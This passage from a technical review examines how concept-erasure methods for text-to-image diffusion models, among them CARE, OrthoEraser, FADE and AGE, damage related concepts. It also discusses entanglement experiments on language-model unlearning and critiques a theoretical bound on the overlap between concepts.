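Several methods from 2026 try to remove less of what the target shares with other concepts. CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits the value vectors in cross-attention during generation. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts from each value vector v its component along the target's value vector t. CARE keeps this subtraction but uses a different direction d:

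d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t,

v′ = v − δ · (⟨d, v⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩) d.

The rows of B are the value vectors of M kept concepts, called anchors. δ is a gate that opens when v resembles t. The inverse matrix shrinks the parts of t that the anchors share. If γ is very large, d points along t and CARE becomes AdaVD. As γ approaches 0, CARE removes only the part of t that is perpendicular to every anchor, which leaves the anchors unchanged.

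The horse and donkey show what γ trades off. Suppose their value vectors have the same coordinates as their text vectors did, "donkey" is the only anchor and the gate is fully open. Each concept then loses this share of its squared length:

| Direction removed | Horse | Donkey | Jockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own (γ very large) | 100% | 64% | 36% |
| CARE with γ = 0.5 | 76% | 16% | 84% |
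| Perpendicular to the donkey (γ near 0) | 36% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, what remains of the horse's vector points exactly in the donkey's direction. This could be good, since a prompt for a horse might now produce a donkey. But if the anchor is too close to the target, little of the target is left to remove, and the removal may damage an unlisted concept such as the jockey.

Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, usually with six anchors. They measured removal by the target's CLIP score, where lower is better, and damage by the Fréchet inception distance between pictures of kept concepts before and after the removal. When they erased Bruce Lee, his CLIP score fell from 30.8 to 18.4 with CARE and to 20.7 with AdaVD. The distance for Tom Cruise, a kept concept, was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD. CARE also mostly did better than AdaVD on cartoon characters and painters'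 styles.

The trade-off is still visible, though. With γ at 0.05 or 0.10, Bruce Lee's score stayed near 30, so CARE had barely removed him. Anchors closely related to the target worked worst. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's score was 22.6, compared with 19.9 under AdaVD.

In the detailed results, erasing only Snoopy with CARE lowered the CLIP score for SpongeBob from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left it unchanged. Yet by the Fréchet distance, CARE preserved SpongeBob slightly better than AdaVD did. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the evidence that CARE does less damage is weaker for cartoon characters than the main results suggest.

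### Protecting features that react to the edit

CARE depends on a person to choose the anchors. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, find the features to protect automatically, in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one layer as a few active features, each with its own direction. The features that respond most to sensitive prompts, compared with harmless ones, become the sensitive features.
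2. The program subtracts the sensitive features from the activations and runs the autoencoder again. The other features whose values change most are the coupled features.
3. It adds up the directions of the sensitive features, weighted by their activity, and removes from this sum everything that lies in the space spanned by the coupled features.
4. It subtracts what is left from the original activations.

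Step 3 is the same kind of projection that CARE approaches when γ is near 0, but it uses coupled features instead of anchors. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found 646 exposed body parts before the edit and 5 after. The CLIP score on ordinary captions was almost unchanged, at 31.33 compared with 31.34. Editing either of two other layers instead left 17 or 24 detections.

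The comparison with older methods is less reliable. Shi and colleagues report a Fréchet distance from the original model of 22.87 for UCE and 1.15 for their own method, OrthoEraser. But the UCE paper reports 1.82 for the same kind of edit, which would leave OrthoEraser with almost no advantage.

OrthoEraser protects only a fixed number of coupled features, and it finds them with sensitive prompts, so it may miss a harmless feature that these prompts never activate. Ordinary captions don't thoroughly test close neighbours of nudity, such as swimwear or classical statues. The projection also leaves in place any part of the target that lies in the protected space. Only 5 detections remained, so that part seems to have mattered little for nudity, but it could matter more for similar concepts such as a horse and a donkey.

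### Erasing one component of a concept

In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) split the target into parts. They take the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the target's name, and train a small network to write it as a sum of four components. The components differ in whether they change with the starting noise and whether they change with the text vector.

To give the components these roles, the training procedure compares two versions of the difference that use the same text but different noise. It swaps the components that should not depend on noise and penalises the network if the reconstructions change. A second comparison does the same with slightly altered text vectors. Zhao and colleagues assume that a concept's essential part is robust to noise and sensitive to text, and they fine-tune the cross-attention layers to change this component while keeping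 the other three unchanged.

They tested the method on the ten object classes from the UCE experiment. All the methods in the table used the same extra safeguard, a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the empty prompt.

| Method | Target still recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| UCE | 1.9% | 76.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 7.2% | 82.9% |
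| ESD | 15.2% | 83.8% |
| CoreUnlearn | 9.4% | 87.8% |

CoreUnlearn did the least damage but removed less of the target than UCE did. UCE's losses on the other classes were much larger here than in its own paper, so its side effects seem to depend heavily on the test set-up.

None of the four roles refers to neighbouring concepts, such as donkeys when the target is horses. Having four legs and a mane probably varies little with the starting noise and a lot with the text, so it would belong to the component that CoreUnlearn erases, even though images of donkeys also require it. The method may separate a horse from its background better than from a donkey. The ten classes are too different to test this.

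### From one layer to the finished picture

These calculations describe a single linear step, but a generator as a whole is not linear. Suppose one activation is 0 in pictures without a horse, and +1 or −1 with equal probability in pictures with one. The activation averages 0 in both groups, so it is already linearly guarded and LEACE would leave it unchanged. A later layer could still separate the groups perfectly by computing the activation's absolute value.

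*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* names this as the main weakness of linear erasure. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no general edit can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier and also leave the rest of the activations intact. Erasing the concept at every layer helps, but each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so the engineer has to compute the edits in order, from first layer to last. In the experiments on language models, these successive edits sometimes made the activations grow until the computation failed, and the researchers had to mix in some of the perpendicular projection to limit the growth.

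In an image generator, a concept can also reach the picture through parts of the model that an edit doesn't change. UCE changes only the keys and values computed from text, leaving self-attention and the other layers as they were. Gong and colleagues found that a model edited with UCE could still produce nudity, even though the word "nudity" now led to landscapes and other unrelated pictures.

The non-linearity also makes collateral damage harder to predict. Moving a donkey's value vector by 0.8d will not necessarily make the donkey look 80% wrong. Later layers may correct a moderate shift completely, while a slightly larger shift may produce a different animal.

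## Measured damage to related concepts, and a test of its cause

To measure collateral damage in finished pictures, researchers have erased concepts from real generators and checked what happened to the others.

### Four kinds of neighbour

Amara and colleagues built a benchmark called EraseBench, with more than 100 concepts that the unedited generator could draw well. They paired each target with neighbours of one of four kinds:

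- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of the same narrow class, such as a goldfish and a guppy
- things that people name together, such as the sun and the moon.

The researchers erased targets from Stable Diffusion with five methods: ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler. MACE adds small trained modules to a closed-form edit, AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to bring the target back, and Receler combines such training with small add-on "erasers". For each concept, the researchers used more than ten prompts and generated ten pictures per prompt. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the requested concept. The first column covers the erased objects, and the others cover concepts that should have survived.

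| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE did the least damage but also left the most targets in place. The other four methods each lowered scores for similar objects by about 20 points, even though ESD left three times as many targets in place as Receler did. So more thorough removal doesn't always do more damage. The two methods with adversarial training did the most damage to artists' styles, and Receler also reduced recognition of concepts like the guppy from 92.1% to 36.7%.

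Pictures of related concepts can remain recognizable even as their quality falls. Amara and colleagues scored pictures for visible flaws using a model trained on human ratings, where a higher score means fewer flaws. After they erased "cat" with UCE, the score for related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4, a drop similar to those from MACE and AdvUnlearn. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of pictures of surviving concepts, and mostly preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's for overall quality and lack of distortion.

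An obvious remedy is to specify which neighbouring concepts the method should preserve. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat", they added concepts such as "tiger" and "panther" to the preservation list one at a time. Images of the neighbours improved, though not to their original quality, and cats gradually reappeared. UCE's formula has the same trade-off in the horse-and-donkey example, where protecting "donkey" made "horse" move less than intended.

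Erasing a target along with its synonyms helped preserve the quality of similar objects. Their average quality score was 78.3, compared with 71.9 after erasing the target alone and 71.4 after erasing it with an unrelated target.

### Red cars and red buses

Erasing a concept should also erase its narrower versions. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 79 everyday objects in 11 broad classes, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt named an object and could add a size, a colour and a material. Each attribute had three possible values or could be left out, which gave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. If the target is "car", all 64 car prompts should stop working and all the others should still work.

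The tests covered UCE, ESD, MACE, AdvUnlearn, RECE (by Gong and colleagues) and SPM, which attaches small adapters to the model. Measured with CLIP, prompts that should have stopped working still succeeded in 23% to 34% of cases, down from 93%, while prompts that should have kept working succeeded in only 53% to 67%, down from 92%.

Both kinds of error depended on how close a prompt was to the target, measured by the cosine between their text vectors or by the number of attributes that differed. Prompts close to the target mostly stopped working, whether or not they should have, while distant ones mostly kept working. Erasing "car" could therefore leave "red car" intact, while erasing "red car" damaged "red bus". In one set of examples, every method that erased "blue couch" also left the image generator unable to draw a blue chair.

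This suggests that the methods remove a region around a phrase, and that the region doesn't match the boundaries of the concept. A stronger edit would remove more of the red cars but also damage more buses.

The mismatch is even larger for broad targets. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", they prompted the generator for specific vehicles, such as cars and buses, with and without attributes. CLIP still detected a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the pictures, compared with 96% before the erasure. Erasure worked best for kitchen and indoor objects, but the broad class still appeared in 57% to 66% of those pictures.

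Removing a concept also made the model assign attributes to the wrong object more often. Given a prompt such as "a wooden bench and a bird", the unedited model made this error (drawing a wooden bird, for instance) in about 35% of pictures. After the concept "bench" was removed, the rate rose to between 52% and 61%. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage, which is different from leakage of the target itself. The attention maps show the weight for "wooden" moving from the bench to the bird.

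Benches and birds have little in common, so shared features are probably not the main cause here. The word "wooden" is still in the prompt, and the bird is the only object left for it to describe. So some side effects of erasure would occur even if the generator stored the two objects completely separately.

### Counting, colours and positions

Removing a concept can also damage images generated from prompts that have no obvious connection to it. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods, one of them in two versions. They tested the models on harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog", using two benchmarks that check whether a picture has the right number, colours and arrangement of objects.

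The table shows selected results on the larger benchmark, T2I-CompBench++. The figures for colours, positions and counting are percentage changes from the original model's score. The last column gives the change on nudity prompts that were rewritten, for example from "a naked man" to "a man".

| Method | Nudity removed | Colours | Positions | Counting | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
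| ResAlign-u | 100% | −8.7 | −11.4 | −2.8 | −11.4 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −1.7 | −31.2 | +1.4 | −14.7 |
| UCE | 93.5% | −1.6 | −21.6 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −27.2 | −26.3 | −9.7 | −9.2 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −26.2 | −52.5 | −20.2 | −36.6 |
| SPM | 59.0% | −3.2 | +7.2 | −0.2 | −2.9 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −97.1 | −100.0 | −90.4 | −92.7 |

Over all 17 versions, the average loss was 41% for positions, 29% for colours and 23% for counting. A few methods that nearly destroyed the model account for much of this loss. Two of them often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, and EraseDiff tended to put a generic figure in the middle of the picture whatever the prompt. The median losses were lower, at 31% for positions, 15% for colours and 5% for counting.

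The figures for positions also need care, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already bad at positions. On the other benchmark, GenEval, it scored only 0.033 out of 1 for placing objects correctly, so UCE's loss of 38.5% there is a fall from 0.033 to 0.020.

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that there is a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and preserving the ability to combine objects and attributes, though their results include exceptions. ACE removed nearly all the nudity and left the average score on T2I-CompBench++ unchanged, and ResAlign-u removed all of it with an average loss of 2.8%. Both methods lost more on the rewritten prompts, which are the harmless prompts closest to the target. A careful method can apparently avoid most of the general damage, but has more difficulty preserving content closely related to the target.

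### Where the damage goes

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped the damage more systematically. They chose 25 concepts in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment). Each group has one main concept, such as the English springer, and four others that an image classifier often listed among its top ten guesses for pictures of the main one. For each concept, they generated 500 pictures before and after an erasure and counted how often the classifier's top five guesses included it. The damage that erasing concept e does to concept j is

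Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − Gₑ(j),

where G₀ is the share before the erasure and Gₑ the share after it. These numbers form a graph, in which a strong link from e to j means that erasing e harms j.

The graph has three notable properties:

- Damage is local. Erasing "English springer" harmed the other dogs but mostly spared the vehicles and buildings.
- It is not symmetric. Erasing one concept can harm another more than the reverse.
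- Some concepts are fragile. "Oboe" and "bell cote" suffered whatever Bui and colleagues erased, including "Taylor Swift" and "Van Gogh".

The original model was already poor at the two fragile concepts, drawing them recognisably only about 60% of the time. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "projector" replaced "oboe". Developers could look for fragile concepts before an erasure by checking which ones the model can barely draw. The asymmetry matters for prediction because the cosine between two concepts is the same in both directions and so can't fully explain the damage.

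Most erasure methods train the model to treat the target as something else, often an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for each main concept. A synonym did the least damage but hardly removed the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt, and a general term such as "dog" still harmed the other breeds. In all five groups, the best replacement was a closely related concept that was not a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

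A close replacement requires a smaller change to the model. In the earlier example, "horse" was (1, 0) and "donkey" was (0.8, 0.6), about 0.63 apart. An unrelated concept of the same length, perpendicular to "horse", is about 1.41 away. If the layer's outputs are spaced like the text vectors, replacing "horse" with "donkey" takes an edit less than half as large as replacing it with the unrelated concept, and everything near "horse" moves less than half as far. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that models lose more of their other abilities when the erasure objective requires a larger change.

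Bui and colleagues automated the choice in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). With e as the target, r as the replacement, and ε and ε′ as the noise predictions of the original and edited models, it solves

min over ε′, max over r, of ‖ε′(e) − ε(r)‖² + λ‖ε′(r) − ε(r)‖².

The search looks for an r that makes both terms large. The first term is large when r differs from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit has disturbed r, which usually means that r is a close neighbour of the target. Training then changes the model to reduce both terms, which redirects the target to r and repairs the damage to r. To limit computation, the search covers only mixtures of the 100 concepts closest to the target.

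In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Bui and colleagues erased five of the ten object classes from the ESD experiments at once:

| Method | Erased classes absent | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

These figures use the classifier's top five guesses. When only its first guess counts, the figure for the other classes was 73.6% with AGE, compared with 78.0% for the original model. AGE's advantage over ESD was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the top-five figure for the other classes fell from 98.2% to 83.4% with AGE and to 75.5% with ESD.

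A close replacement is harmless when the target is a dog breed, but it may be a poor solution for a living painter if the closest match is another living painter with a similar style. For nudity, the search selected concepts such as "model", "drawing" and "toy", which seem acceptable, but someone would have to check the replacements for each new target.

### Protecting the closest neighbours

*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) introduces FADE, a method whose targets also include dog breeds. FADE first finds the target's neighbours automatically by generating images of many concepts, averaging the image features for each concept, and selecting the five concepts whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to the target's.

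Training then reduces a weighted sum of three losses, which change only a small set of added weights:

1. The erasing loss is max(0, D(neighbours) − D(target) + δ). Each D is the average squared distance from the edited model's prediction for the target to the original model's predictions, either for the neighbours or for the target itself. The loss is zero once the new prediction is closer to the neighbours than to the old target by a margin δ.
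2. The guidance loss pulls the prediction for the target towards that for a neutral concept.
3. The adjacency loss penalises any change in the predictions for the neighbours.

The erasing loss therefore also redirects the target towards its neighbours, much like the replacements that worked best for Bui and colleagues. Thakral and colleagues erased three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Averaged over the nine targets, the results were:

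| Method | Target removed | Five closest neighbours recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Receler | 100% | 1.8% |
| ESD | 100% | 21.4% |
| UCE | 99.4% | 44.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| SPM | 69.7% | 77.9% |
| FADE | 99.9% | 93.3% |

ESD began to damage neighbouring concepts at about 78% similarity to the target, and SPM at about 90%. These tests are much harder than ones using concepts as different as a church and a golf ball. Receler, which kept about 65% of similar objects in EraseBench, kept almost none of the related breeds and species here.

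FADE's result suggests that much of the damage from older methods is avoidable, even for very similar concepts. But the five neighbours in the table are the same ones that the adjacency loss protects, which is a reason for caution. In a separate test on the ten object classes from the ESD experiments, recognition of the other classes fell by at most about three points, but those classes are not close neighbours.

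The results also scored lower with human judges than with classifiers. Forty participants judged whether the target had gone and whether its neighbours remained. FADE scored 59.5 on the harmonic mean of the two measures, while its classifier-based score was above 94 for every target. It still had the highest human score, ahead of Concept Ablation at 49.4. Some participants may have struggled to tell similar breeds apart, although they had seen real examples.

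It is also unclear why FADE works. Its adjacency loss was supposed to protect neighbouring concepts, but it was evidently essential for removing the target as well. When Thakral and colleagues left it out for the Welsh springer spaniel, recognition of the neighbours fell from 92.6% to 80.2%, and removal of the target fell from 99.6% to 25.4%.

### Does entanglement cause the damage?

In all these experiments, damage tends to be worst for concepts closely related to the target. Shared latents or activations would produce this pattern, and researchers often give that explanation. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), for example, attributes interference to features that related concepts share. But related concepts also have similar prompts and pictures, and classifiers confuse them more easily. A correlation between closeness and damage can't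 distinguish between these explanations.

A better test would vary only how entangled the model is and keep the data, concepts and removal methods the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran such a test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, though on text models rather than image generators. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees, and then tried to make each model forget biology.

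They divided the articles into three groups. Biology, the knowledge to forget, made up about 3.7% of the training text. Medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment formed a group of adjacent topics. Everything else was the knowledge to retain.

To separate biology, they used Selective Gradient Masking, which controls which weights learn from which text. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the feed-forward part for biology. Training then treated the texts in three ways:

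- Biology texts changed only the reserved weights.
- For a random 10% of the other texts, the program switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
- The remaining 90% of the other texts changed all the weights as usual.

The six models used this procedure for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training, with ordinary training before it. To check that it worked, Wybitul and colleagues compared the models' final-layer activations for 1,024 texts from each group. By three measures, the biology activations moved further from those of the other groups as the share of masked training increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models formed two clusters, one more entangled than the other. The activations for retained and adjacent texts also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

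They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about the reserved weights:

- Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) makes the model worse at predicting biology texts while training it on the retained ones.
- Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) trains on the retained texts while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for biology texts in random directions and holds those for retained texts in place.

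Wybitul and colleagues ran each method at four to six settings, with five random seeds per setting. They compared the models at the point where the prediction loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. They measured damage as the rise in loss on the retained texts, relative to the same model before unlearning.

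| Method | Cost in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | Adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| WDR | about 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

This is the most direct evidence that entanglement contributes to collateral damage. The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the difference. The three methods work in quite different ways, so their agreement strengthens the evidence.

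The evidence is weaker for some methods than for others. For WDR, the standard errors of the different models overlap. With RMU, the model with 20% masked training did about as well as the disentangled ones, which doesn't fit the pattern. RMU may have damaged adjacent topics too little for any ordering of the models to show.

Wybitul and colleagues also acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. Localisation is an obvious candidate, because Selective Gradient Masking was designed to concentrate a subject in a few weights, and that alone might make the knowledge easier to remove. An experiment that spread biology over the whole network, but in separate directions, could help to distinguish the effect of localisation from that of entanglement.

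The choice of method mattered even more than the degree of entanglement. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage as WDR, while disentanglement reduced damage by a factor of four at most. The same was true of the image generators, where FADE preserved far more neighbours than ESD in the same original model. So entanglement seems to make damage worse, but it doesn't alone determine how much damage a method will do.

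It's reasonable to expect a similar effect in image generators, because they also learn shared internal representations and the linear calculations for removing a direction apply to them too. But the size of the effect could be very different, because biology is a whole subject with its own vocabulary, whereas someone who erases "horse" wants to keep donkeys, which look almost the same. The adjacent topics are the closer comparison, and the evidence there was clear for only one method.

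### Image models with removable parts

If separating concepts reduces the damage that removing one does to others, developers could build that separation into image models from the start. Selective Gradient Masking is a variant of gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing* and tested on a small image model. They trained an autoencoder to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild them. Pictures of 0 to 4 could change only how the encoder produced the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only the other 16. A penalty on large values encouraged each half to stay near zero for digits assigned to the other half.

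Another decoder, trained on the second half alone to check the separation, rebuilt 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only one of the two sets of digits could still encode the other set well enough to rebuild it, so the separation was not due to the digits naturally having little in common.

The researchers also found that routing can capture more than the labelled examples, an effect they call absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of a language model's activations, words such as "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas" also became associated with that coordinate. Absorption could reduce leakage, since nobody can label every picture related to a target, but it could also increase collateral damage. Someone removing California would want to remove Sacramento too, but not Texas, and a coordinate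 for horses might similarly absorb donkeys.

Full image generators with removable parts also exist. In *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023), Golatkar, Achille and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model, or a separate set of small add-on weights, for each source of training data. At each step of generation, the program combines their predictions:

s(x, t) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x, t) · sᵢ(x, t).

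Here sᵢ is the direction in which part i would change the noisy picture x at step t, and wᵢ is the probability that x came from source i. A small classifier estimates these probabilities. In theory, ideal parts combined this way give the same result as one ideal model trained on all the data. The developer removes a source by deleting its part.

The loss of quality was modest. The average Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) on collections of pets, birds and cars was 5.93 for a single model and 6.54 for one with eight parts. The main practical drawbacks are extra weights and slower generation, since several parts may have to run at every step.

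Deleting a part reliably removes what the model learned from one source, but a concept may appear in many sources. Horses appear in pictures of farms, parades and films, so a developer would have to find all the pictures with horses and put them in the same part. Golatkar and colleagues also started from pretrained models to reduce training and keep quality high, so anything those models had already learned about horses would survive the deletion.

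Concept bottleneck generators separate concepts instead of data sources. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes them as turning the random latents z into a list c of named concepts, then computing the picture from c. Users can change one entry, for example from "smiling" to "not smiling", before the model generates the picture. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a concept bottleneck to an already trained generator.

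No list of concepts covers everything in a picture, so these generators also have an unnamed channel for the rest. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), training encourages this channel to be perpendicular to the named concepts, so that it holds different information. But perpendicular directions may not be enough to keep the information separate, as with age and eyeglasses in StyleGAN. If the unnamed channel still contains some information about horses, setting the named "horse" entry to "absent" may not keep horses out of the picture.

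## How overlap between concepts limits removal

Removal methods differ widely in how much they damage other concepts, but Wang and colleagues argue that none can avoid this damage altogether. In their account, related concepts overlap in a generator's activation space, so any thorough removal must disturb the concepts related to its target by some minimum amount. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) had already stated theorems to similar effect. Wang and colleagues also estimated the overlap for particular targets and compared it with the damage that existing methods do.

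### Activation regions and the overlap coefficient

The argument concerns one cross-attention layer of the U-Net at one denoising step, where each prompt p produces an activation vector Φ(p), averaged over all positions in the image. A concept's activation region is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose images show the concept. Wang and colleagues thicken each region by adding all points within a distance ρ of it, so that it has a volume.

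The overlap coefficient κ of a target u is the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

κ = vol(Rᵤ ∩ ⋃ R_c) / vol(Rᵤ),

where Rᵤ is the target's thickened region and the union runs over the regions R_c of all other concepts. If κ is 0, the target has its region to itself. If κ is 0.8 for "horse", four-fifths of the horse's region also belongs to ponies, donkeys or something else.

Two more quantities describe how well a removal works:

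- Removal is robust within ε if the edited model shows the target with probability at most ε for every possible prompt, including prompts that never name the target.
- The preservation error γ is a limit on how far the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, on average. Every other concept has the same weight in this average.

### The bound and its proof

The main theorem states that

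γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

The constant L describes how sensitive pictures are to activations. If an activation moves by a distance d, the probability that the picture shows a given concept changes by at most L·d. Wang and colleagues estimate L at about 0.174. For ε = 0.05, activations for the target must move by at least 0.95/0.174 ≈ 5.5. They estimate κ at 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle", so γ is at least 4.9 for dogs and 1.5 for castles. If κ is above 0, ε and γ can't both be 0.

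The proof has three steps:

1. Take a prompt that shows the target. The probability of seeing the target is 1 before the edit and at most ε after it. It has changed by at least 1 − ε, so the activation has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. Part of the target's region also belongs to other concepts. Prompts for those concepts whose activations fall in the shared part move at least as far.
3. At least a share κ of all prompts for other concepts fall in the shared part. The average movement over those prompts is therefore at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

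These steps do not depend on a particular method, so Wang and colleagues apply the bound to fine-tuning, closed-form edits and intervention during generation.

### Objections to the proof

Wang and colleagues estimated L from pairs of prompts in the unedited model. They replaced a concept with a synonym, a related concept or an unrelated one, or changed the scene, and compared the change in the picture with the change in the activation. But step 1 of the proof compares the same prompt in two models. If an edit acted only on later layers, the horse could disappear from the picture while the activation at the chosen layer stayed the same, and no finite L would cover that edit. They acknowledge that one layer doesn't determine the picture, and treat L as a constant of the whole network, but they didn't measure it across an edit.

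Step 2 is weaker because the minimum movement follows only for prompts that show the target, and the proof extends it to neighbours' prompts "by continuity". Suppose the original model produces a horse with probability 0 for a donkey prompt and 1 for a horse prompt. If L is 0.174, the activations for the two prompts must be at least 1/0.174 ≈ 5.7 apart, so the donkey prompt can be in the horse's region only if the thickening ρ is at least that large. The proof therefore extends a movement of 5.5 across a gap of at least 5.7, and continuity does not guarantee any movement at that distance.

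This extension also rules out edits that use other information to distinguish the two animals, such as the words of the prompt, the activations at other layers or the detail lost in averaging over positions. The original model has such information, since it draws horses and donkeys differently. An extreme example is a generator that checks each finished picture for a horse and, if it finds one, starts again with a prompt for a donkey. Apart from the checker's mistakes, prompts for donkeys would give the same pictures as before, however large κ was. This is closer to a filter than to erasure, but it satisfies the definition of robust removal.

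In practice, removing one concept also affects related ones. Wang and colleagues removed "horse" with six methods and measured how far the activations moved. With every method, the activations moved further for prompts about ponies, donkeys and deer than for prompts about castles and cars. With TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons it associates with the target, the average movement was 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for the related animals and 3.1 for the unrelated concepts. These measurements cover six existing methods, and a different edit might affect related concepts less.

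Step 3 fails on Wang and colleagues' own figures. Their experiments use 65 concepts. Of the 64 besides "dog", five are its neighbours, and Wang and colleagues describe its overlap with the other 59 as negligible. Since every concept has the same weight, at most 5/64 ≈ 0.08 of the non-target prompts can fall in the shared part, but the proof requires 0.89. Using 0.08 lowers the minimum for dogs from 4.9 to about 0.4.

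Averaging over the neighbours only would be a natural repair, but it isn't enough. κ is the share of the target's region that neighbours cover, while the proof needs the share of the neighbours' prompts that fall inside the target's region. If the neighbours' regions were ten times as large as the dog's in total, they could cover 89% of it even though less than a tenth of their own volume lay inside it. Calling the share that the proof needs q, the repaired bound would be

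average movement of neighbours ≥ q(1 − ε)/L,

and it would still depend on step 2. Anyone with the recorded activations could estimate q, but Wang and colleagues report only κ.

Even a repaired bound would be about activations and not pictures. L limits how much a picture can change when its activation moves, but a large movement need not change the picture at all. In another measurement, on a different scale, removing "dog" moved the neighbours' activations by 235 with ESD and by 257 with STEREO, a method that trains against attempts to bring the target back. Yet the neighbours stayed 93.5% as recognisable as before with ESD and only 1.8% with STEREO. (ESD also removed fewer dogs, 75% compared with 100%.)

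The theorem therefore doesn't prove that removing horses must harm donkeys. Its conclusion is better supported for prompts whose images show the target. A mare is a horse, so a model that can no longer draw horses must produce different images for the prompt "mare".

### Estimating the overlap

Nobody can compute the volume of these regions directly, because the activation space has too many dimensions. Wang and colleagues instead estimate κ from samples:

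1. For each concept, they run 50 prompts that differ only in the concept's name. They record the averaged activation in the U-Net's middle block, at step 25 of 50.
2. For each target, they pick ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated concepts. A candidate counts as a neighbour if its mean activation is close enough to the target's, with a threshold that depends on the distances within this group.
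3. They set ρ to the median distance between the target's own samples.
4. The estimate is the share of the target's samples that have at least one neighbour's sample within ρ.

Mares alone cover 78% of the "horse" samples. Adding ponies raises this to 81%, and the other five neighbours add nothing. Donkeys alone cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. If an engineer wanted to keep only donkeys, zebras and mules, the overlap would therefore be between 41% and 81%.

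The estimate depends on where and when one looks:

| Where measured | Castle | Cat | Horse | Bear | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle block, step 10 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Middle block, step 25 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Middle block, step 40 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Earlier layer, step 25 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Later layer, step 25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
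| Still later layer, step 25 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

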